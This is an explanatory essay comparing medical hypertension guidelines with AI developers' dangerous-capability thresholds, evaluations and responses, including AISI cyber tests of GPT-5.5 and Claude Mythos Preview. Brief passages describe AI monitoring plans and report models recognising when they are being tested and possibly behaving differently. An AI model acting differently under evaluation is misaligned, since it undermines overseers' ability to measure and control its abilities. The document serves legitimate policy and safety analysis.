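The American College of Cardiology's summary of the paper, *Harmonization of ACC/AHA and ESC/ESH BP/Hypertension Guidelines*, counts 106 formal recommendations in the American guideline and 122 in the European. Both panels wanted doctors to use validated devices, take several readings and confirm the diagnosis outside the clinic. Both based treatment partly on overall risk and recommended much the same lifestyle changes. The European panel was more gradual, recommending that low- and moderate-risk patients at 140/90 try three months of lifestyle changes before starting drugs.

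When the paper came out, doctors on the two sides of the Atlantic were using two sets of names for blood pressure readings. The next round of guidelines did not bring a common definition, and three years after the paper there were three sets.

### What has converged and what has not

Treatment changed more than the labels did. The table compares the guidelines that Whelton and colleagues examined with the current ones.

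| Question | 2017 American and 2018 European guidelines | Current guidelines | Has the gap narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does hypertension start? | 130/80 in the United States, 140/90 in Europe | The same | No |
| How many sets of names are in use? | Two | Three | No, it has widened |
| Do low-risk people at 140/90 get drugs at once? | Yes in the United States, usually not in Europe | Yes for the AHA/ACC and ESC; the ESH allows a delay for some | Yes, between the AHA/ACC and ESC |
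| Do low-risk people at 130–139 systolic get drugs? | No on either side | Only under the AHA/ACC, after lifestyle changes | No, it has widened |
| What is the usual systolic target? | Below 130 in the United States; below 140 first in Europe, then about 130 | Below 130 for the AHA/ACC; 120–129 for the ESC; below 140 and then below 130 for the ESH | Yes, mainly between the AHA/ACC and ESC |

The ESC now defines hypertension as the ESH does, but is closer to the Americans on treatment, except for low-risk people below 140/90. It is also closer to the Americans on the choice of drugs. Grassi (2025), in *Comparison of European vs American High Blood Pressure Guidelines*, notes that the ESH still counts beta-blockers, which slow the heart, among its main drugs for high blood pressure, while the AHA/ACC and ESC reserve them for particular conditions such as heart failure.

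Reviewers disagree about how far targets have converged. Vemu, Yang and Ebinger (2024), in *Moving Toward a Consensus*, compared the ESH's 2023 guideline with the 2017 American guideline and saw a consensus on aiming below 130/80 for high-risk patients and for people aged 18 to 79. Grassi, who helped write the ESH guideline, gives its target as below 140/80 and describes it as less intensive than the other two. They differ because the ESH sets two goals in sequence, and Grassi cites the first while Vemu and colleagues cite the second. The guidelines lead to nearly the same pressure in a patient who tolerates drugs well, but a patient who gets dizzy at 135 has already met the ESH's first goal without reaching the American target.

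Flacco and colleagues compared a wider group of bodies and describe the last decade as a period of divergence. The WHO, the ISH and Britain's NICE still give 140/90 as the general threshold and target, while the American (AHA/ACC) and European (ESC) heart societies have lowered their targets. In coming to agree with each other, the American and European societies have moved further from some of the bodies that advise doctors elsewhere.

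The names still confuse even specialists. Grassi writes that the AHA/ACC and ESC both treat readings below 120/80 as normal or "non-elevated", but Zeniodi and colleagues report that the ESC's diastolic limit is 70. Kanbay and colleagues ask the societies to agree on both names and targets.

### KDIGO avoids the word "hypertension"

The kidney organisation KDIGO's 2024 guideline gives a measurement method and a systolic target below 120 for people with chronic kidney disease. According to Kanbay and colleagues, it does not use the word "hypertension" when discussing treatment decisions. A doctor can follow this advice without deciding whether a patient at 134/78 has hypertension, elevated pressure or high-normal pressure.

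This is easier for KDIGO than it would be for a heart society, because KDIGO's patients have already been diagnosed with kidney disease, which puts them at high risk and brings them to a doctor. A guideline for all adults has to help doctors pick out the people who need attention, and health services need a definition to count them.

Leaving out the label also did not settle the treatment target. The AHA/ACC's standard systolic target is 10 mmHg higher than KDIGO's. Vemu and colleagues give the ESH's target for people with kidney disease as below 140/90, but Kanbay and colleagues include the ESH in a general agreement on 130/80. A patient with kidney disease and a treated systolic pressure of 134 could be well controlled by the ESH's target and 14 mmHg too high by KDIGO's.

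### How diabetes got a shared cut-off

Diabetes specialists have come closer to a common definition. The HbA1c test measures the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects their average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. The American Diabetes Association adopted an HbA1c of 6.5% as a cut-off for diabetes in 2010, and the WHO did the same in 2011.

They could not sensibly have done so twenty years earlier, because laboratories used different methods and two of them could report clearly different results for the same blood sample. In 1993 a large American trial of people with type 1 diabetes showed that tighter control of blood sugar reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The trial had measured HbA1c in a consistent way, so doctors who wanted to use its results needed their own laboratories' measurements to match it. From 1996 an American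 programme certified test manufacturers and laboratories whose results agreed with the trial's method.

Laboratory scientists later developed a more exact international reference method, which gives results in millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin. They compared the two systems on shared samples and derived a formula for converting between them:

**HbA1c in % = 0.0915 × HbA1c in mmol/mol + 2.15**

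An HbA1c result of 48 mmol/mol equals about 6.5%, so Europeans and Americans can report the test in different units and still agree about who is above the cut-off for diabetes. Doctors have no equally reliable formula for converting a routine blood pressure reading into the reading that the SPRINT trial's method would have given.

Good measurement made a shared cut-off possible, but the specialists still had to choose the number. In 2009 a committee with members appointed by the American, European and international diabetes organisations recommended 6.5%. It relied mainly on studies of retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. Moderate retinopathy is rare below about 6.5% and becomes much more common above it. This change gave the committee a reason to choose a number in that region, although it is not perfectly sharp. Deaths from heart disease and stroke rise steadily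 with blood pressure, so they give no similar reason to choose a particular blood pressure cut-off.

The timing probably helped too. Neither the American Diabetes Association nor the WHO had previously recommended HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes, so neither had to abandon an old cut-off. The blood pressure societies each have an established cut-off, and changing it would relabel millions of people.

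The agreement does not extend to results below 6.5%. The American Diabetes Association diagnoses prediabetes, a raised risk of developing diabetes, from 5.7%. The 2009 committee had suggested paying particular attention to people from 6.0%, and the WHO decided that the evidence did not support a formal recommendation on results below 6.5%. Someone with an HbA1c of 5.8% therefore has prediabetes under the American definition but no HbA1c diagnosis under the WHO's. The two organisations also differ on the older fasting glucose test, with the American range starting at 100 milligrams per decilitre and the WHO's at 110.

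Laboratories measure an HbA1c of 5.8% about as well as one of 6.5%, so poor measurement does not explain this disagreement. Below 6.5%, specialists can't rely on the eye studies and have to decide how high a person's future risk must be to warrant a label. The blood pressure panels face the same decision for everyone between 130/80 and 139/89.

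## How do AI developers' thresholds differ?

Medical societies set different cut-offs for high blood pressure, but they all measure it in mmHg. AI developers have no shared unit for dangerous abilities, so they describe their thresholds in words. How similar two descriptions sound doesn't reliably show whether they lead to the same decision. That depends on whose abilities the model must raise to meet the threshold, what baseline the company compares them with, how much harm could follow, and what the company will do in response.

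*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). It uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, and a February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since revised four times.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than an August risk report. OpenAI has kept version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) since April 2025. When it published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the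 most serious risks.

Some AI developers' policies change much faster than medical cut-offs. European societies have defined hypertension as starting at 140/90 since 2003, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What twelve safety frameworks share

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, counted which elements appear in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The table gives the results from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

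| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Rules on when to run evaluations | 9 |
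| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Three frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds. Companies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Most companies therefore organise their frameworks in much the same way, but you can't tell from the counts whether two of them would act on the same test result. All four medical bodies have a treatment threshold too, and they still disagree about a low-risk patient at 134/78. METR warns that each framework takes its own approach. It also counted Anthropic under version 2.2 of its framework, which promised adequate safeguards whatever competitors did, a promise Anthropic has since dropped.

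### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Whose ability rises | Compared with | Harm | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | Capability |
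| OpenAI High | A "novice" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Capability |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with laboratory equipment | Not stated | A "highly dangerous" new threat, or, for a model working alone, any regulated or new one | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |

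The thresholds for helping inexperienced people differ mostly in wording. Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person, someone with basic technical training whom the model helps to make a known kind of weapon. A model that clearly gave such people a workable route to a mass-casualty weapon would almost certainly cross both thresholds, and Google DeepMind's as well. A less capable model could help them create the weapon but not deploy it, which would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

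The choice of baseline could change a decision. OpenAI's "2021" baseline and Google DeepMind's "without generative AI" baseline are nearly the same, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the AI available in 2023, which was already somewhat useful.

Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 on a planning test with the tools of 2021, 35 with the best AI models of 2023, 50 with a model already on the market, and 55 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 35 points over the 2021 tools, 20 over the 2023 models, and 5 over the model already on the market. If a company required safeguards at 25 points of uplift, the new model would need them only if the company used the 2021 tools as its baseline.

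A fixed date also keeps the threshold from rising with each release. A company that compared each model with the previous one could release ten models, each 5 points better than the last, without crossing a 25-point threshold.

The upper thresholds differ in substance. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. The model has to help with the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. OpenAI asks whether an expert could develop a dangerous new threat with the model's help, or whether the model could do all the laboratory work without people. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen without people would reach OpenAI's highest level, but under Anthropic's wording it might reach only the lower one, because the weapon is not new.

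The frameworks also cover different weapons. Google DeepMind's includes nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic's did too in version 2.2, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, as OpenAI's do.

### Cyberattacks

| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with | Harm | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | – | – | – |
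| OpenAI High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or find and exploit useful security flaws | Not stated | Larger-scale attacks, with no amount given | Capability |
| OpenAI Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | No amount given | Capability |
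| Google DeepMind | Give attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |

Anthropic never set a formal cyber threshold in this policy. In version 2.2, it listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were unclear. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026, and it is not in the current version.

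Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and guards against cyberattacks. It publishes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, and says this framework covers cyber offence and has a "tiered system" for judging capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports cyber evaluations separately from those under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also describes filters that block risky requests, with a wider safety margin because the model's cyber abilities had grown.

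In the same month that Anthropic dropped the category, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) described every member company as having a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, and its compliance framework still names them, but its better-known policy no longer does.

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. However, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the consequences, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Suppose a model can break into ordinary company networks unaided, but most companies have already used similar tools to find and fix their weak points. OpenAI would count the model as High once tests showed it had this ability. Google DeepMind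 would also have to judge whether attackers could still do enough additional damage to count as severe.

Two careful teams could judge the additional damage differently from the same test results. OpenAI's threshold leaves less to judgement, though its testers still have to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened". Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

### Automated AI research

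If AI sped up AI research, other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, possibly before companies had safeguards ready. The three companies watch both for models that can replace researchers and for faster progress in AI.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its own research staff | Capability |
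| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | Rate of progress |
| OpenAI High | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Capability |
| OpenAI Critical | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time | Progress in 2024 | Capability or rate of progress |
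| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress speeds up substantially | Past rates | Rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The human team | Capability |

These thresholds give no amount of harm, because faster research is not itself the harm.

Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, together they produce a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the normal rate, or about a 59,000-fold gain (9⁵) by the same arithmetic. Progress at three times the normal rate, a 729-fold gain, would be well past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's.

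That difference could change a decision, though OpenAI has other ways to respond earlier. Its High level would probably apply long before progress reached five times the normal rate, and the other half of its Critical definition might too.

The companies also differ on when they can call a threshold crossed. OpenAI's test of speed requires the faster progress to last several months. Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A forecast lets a company prepare before the evidence is complete, but outsiders have little way to check it. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

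Even past progress is hard to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, the reviewers calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97; the threshold was 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

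In July, Anthropic also settled what counts as crossing the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools kept it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The tools would have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but the threshold is meant for research that keeps getting faster. The company wrote that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

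### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Even if AI companies worded their thresholds identically, they could reach different decisions because they choose their own evaluations. Anterola and colleagues report that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The blood pressure societies, by contrast, publish their rules for averaging readings.

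Anthropic used to specify some tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or cause false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It acknowledges the disadvantage that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

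Arguing that a model is below a threshold has become harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, rely more on benchmark scores, according to METR. Outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument. But a score is useful only while the benchmark still measures the danger, and a company that relies on scores may miss an ability the benchmark doesn't cover.

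### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind's thresholds mark the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

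For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For known biological and chemical weapons, what Anthropic says it will do itself is close to what it recommends for the industry. It says it will maintain filters on dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft. It expects these measures to meet its industry recommendation.

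Developers differ more on novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers have defences that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past. It says this would probably require security around level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale.

When AI research crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. It also plans experimental security projects, tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one of these items in October, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. It had compared the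 system with the results of its public reward programmes.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop developing a model that has crossed the threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards for development to continue at its Critical level. So the two companies could agree that a model had automated AI research and still respond differently, as the ESC and ESH can for a low-risk patient at 145/92.

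### What competitors can change

OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their models with a world before modern AI, so a rival's release does not affect whether a model crosses their biological thresholds, though it can affect what a company does next. All three companies acknowledge that one developer's precautions do little for society if others release equally dangerous models without similar precautions.

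According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI added a clause in 2025 under which it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

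Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in 2026 for a similar reason. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models past its AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
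- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety. It will delay as needed until it does.

Neither promise covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Both promises also require good information about competitors, and the company admits it often won't have enough.

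If the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers would pose that risk anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those developers'. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

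Google DeepMind's language is more general. Anterola and colleagues quote the company as saying its framework reduces risk effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

These clauses could lead companies with the same thresholds to act differently. If a rival released a model with dangerous biological abilities and few safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards without changing its thresholds, provided its conditions for doing so were met. Anthropic, however, says it will maintain or improve its current biological protections over time.

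### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which models the rules cover. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations is therefore above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Its classification depends on which threshold is used, as with a blood pressure of 128/82, although there is no dispute about what a calculation is.

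Lawmakers have told AI companies to set capability thresholds but not where to set them. METR quotes the relevant clauses. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. Anthropic had dropped a related commitment, to prepare evaluations for the next level in advance, in March 2025.

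The law is more specific about harm. Anterola and colleagues report that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the property damage must come from a single incident rather than add up over a year.

The companies' own definitions set much higher thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it has not adopted any legal definition. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could count as catastrophic in California but fall far short of the harms either company's voluntary framework is meant to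 prevent.

Both companies deal with the gap by keeping two documents. Anthropic has its compliance framework, and OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI's new document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three categories that METR lists for OpenAI's older framework.

The documents companies write to comply with the law may bind them more tightly than their voluntary ones. According to Anthropic, the consequences under SB 53 for developers that break the commitments in their frameworks include fines. Anthropic's cyber tiers are in the document it wrote to comply with that law, so leaving cyberattacks out of its voluntary policy may matter less than it appears.

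## Has the same AI capability been classified differently?

In April 2026, two AI models with similar hacking ability were classified differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the same test, and each completed it in some attempts. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no equivalent rating because its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, but it restricted access more tightly than OpenAI did.

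This is the closest AI example so far of one blood pressure reading getting two labels. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and Anthropic each rated only their own model, while an American and a German doctor can examine the same patient.

### One test, two models

The test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes, in each attempt. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

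AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI reports 1 in 10 for GPT-5.5 in its system card, a public report on the model's testing. AISI published higher figures for both models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after receiving a newer version of Mythos Preview.

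| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First results | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later results | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

Anterola and colleagues compare 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 with 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview, a wider gap than in either row. Their Mythos Preview figure comes from the later results. They cite OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.5 figure, but the card gives 1 of 10.

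Ten attempts are too few to tell the models apart. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model with 2 successes in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. By the same method, the range is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded 9 times in total, chance alone would produce a split of 3 and 6, or a more uneven one, more than a third of the time.

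Other tests also suggest that the models were similarly capable. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 67%. According to OpenAI, AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its short tasks, but by a margin that could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

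The newer version of Mythos Preview may have been somewhat stronger. It completed a second AISI network, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had both failed to complete it.

### The unrated model had the tighter restrictions

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but below Critical, its top level. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. GPT-5.5 found promising leads but could not turn them into a working attack of the most serious kind. AISI's test could not have shown whether GPT-5.5 was Critical, because the test network was weakly defended.

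The High rating covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, neither of which ever completed The Last Ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to a stronger family of models released in July. Similarly, the American label "stage 2" covers both 145/92 and 185/115.

Mythos Preview would probably have reached OpenAI's High level, since it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the network in the shared test. But that test can't show whether OpenAI would have classified it as High or Critical, because OpenAI decided between those levels using its own tests, which it ran on its own models.

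In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, as part of a programme to improve cyber defences. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, attributes the decision to the model's cyber abilities and says that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

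OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with stronger cyber safeguards than its predecessors had. It also invited security professionals to apply for access to models with fewer safeguards. Someone who compared only the two companies' ratings would therefore have been wrong about which model was harder to obtain.

By June the two companies' arrangements looked more alike. Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of trusted partners. A rating of the underlying model would have been the same for both, although public access to Mythos 5 would have been much more dangerous.

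The missing threshold still mattered because outsiders could not have used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to predict that it would restrict Mythos Preview. The policy left that choice to Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had said in advance what would follow if a model reached High.

### When a company cannot rule out danger

A company can also apply a label before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold, treating the model as dangerous because its tests cannot rule that out. This precautionary classification depends on how uncertain the company is as well as on what the model can do.

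Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. That August, OpenAI similarly rated GPT-5 High in biology without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons.

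The three companies tested different models in different ways against different thresholds, so their classifications don't show that Google DeepMind was the least cautious. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful for this kind of work, or Google DeepMind may have required stronger evidence before it called a threshold crossed. Finding out would require giving all three models the same tests and then asking each company to classify the results.

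GPT-5.5's biology test results left room for disagreement. The model beat the median expert score of 22.1% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but fell short of the experts' 54% on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the model outscored all its human experts on knowledge tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as High, though a company that waited for clear proof of danger might not have.

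Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), helps explain why precaution can make sense. For AI, *H* is the harm from putting safeguards on a model that isn't dangerous, and *B* is the benefit of putting them on one that is. If *B* is 19 times as large as *H*, a company should add safeguards once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Most models near that threshold wouldn't be dangerous, but the benefit of safeguards on the few that were would make up for the harm from unnecessary safeguards on the rest.

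Doctors usually confirm a high reading before they prescribe drugs. A patient at 145/92 loses little by waiting a few weeks for another measurement. A company that releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the harm, particularly if people can download the model. The company therefore has more reason to add safeguards before it finishes testing.

Precaution makes labels harder to compare. If one company labels models it cannot show to be safe and another labels only models it has shown to be dangerous, the same label can mean "possibly dangerous" at the first company and "dangerous" at the second. Readers need to know which kind of decision a company has made. OpenAI often writes that it is "treating" a model as High, which hints that the label is precautionary.

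### How test conditions change the result

A model's classification can also depend on the conditions of the test.

#### Computing budget

A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget on The Last Ones from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company that stopped testing at 10 million tokens could therefore place a model below a threshold that the model would cross at 100 million.

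The right token limit depends on the purpose of the test. AISI also tracks how the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has changed over time, and for this it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it succeeded every time on the sixth too. AISI says that success rates without the limit are so high that it cannot calculate a trend. The low limit lets AISI compare models from different years, but it would be a poor way to show that a model is safe, because the test could miss a dangerous ability, much as a clinic reading misses masked hypertension.

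#### Number of attempts

Testers can report how often a model succeeds or whether it succeeds at least once. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% when each attempt counted separately and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough.

The gap can be larger on difficult tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, ran GPT-5.5 on 11 long cyber challenges. The model solved 7 of them, or 64%, but its average success rate was 26%.

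In its own tests on simulated networks, OpenAI gives the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counts a single success as a pass. If a model had a 10% chance of succeeding at each attempt and the attempts were independent, its chance of passing would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Testers could accurately describe the same model as failing nine times in ten or as very likely to pass. The 10% figure is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who has only one chance, and the 81% figure to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

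#### Tools and model version

Models use tools, such as a program that lets them run commands and check the results. AISI measures trends with a fairly simple set-up and acknowledges that a better one would raise the scores. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because more training, longer attempts or different tools could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between AISI's two sets of results, although chance may explain part of the increase. The newer version also completed AISI's industrial network, which the first version had failed to do, so evaluating the first version would not have been enough to classify the second.

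#### Safeguards

To measure what a model can do, testers usually need to switch off its safeguards. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, the model refused so often that the results were hard to interpret.

To estimate the danger from a public release, testers also need results with the safeguards on, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to release than a weaker model with none. A capability rating alone does not measure that danger, just as a patient's blood pressure before treatment does not show how well their drugs are working.

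Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4.

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

In August 2026, OpenAI classified a model at its highest level, Critical, as a precaution. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it was still developing. Before it had finished testing, it tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

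OpenAI had stronger evidence by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI now said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

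The definition of Critical had not changed since 7 August, but OpenAI's assessment of Astra had. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that the model had the ability, and later said it believed the model had it. Both statements led to stronger safeguards, but only the second was a finding about what Astra could do.

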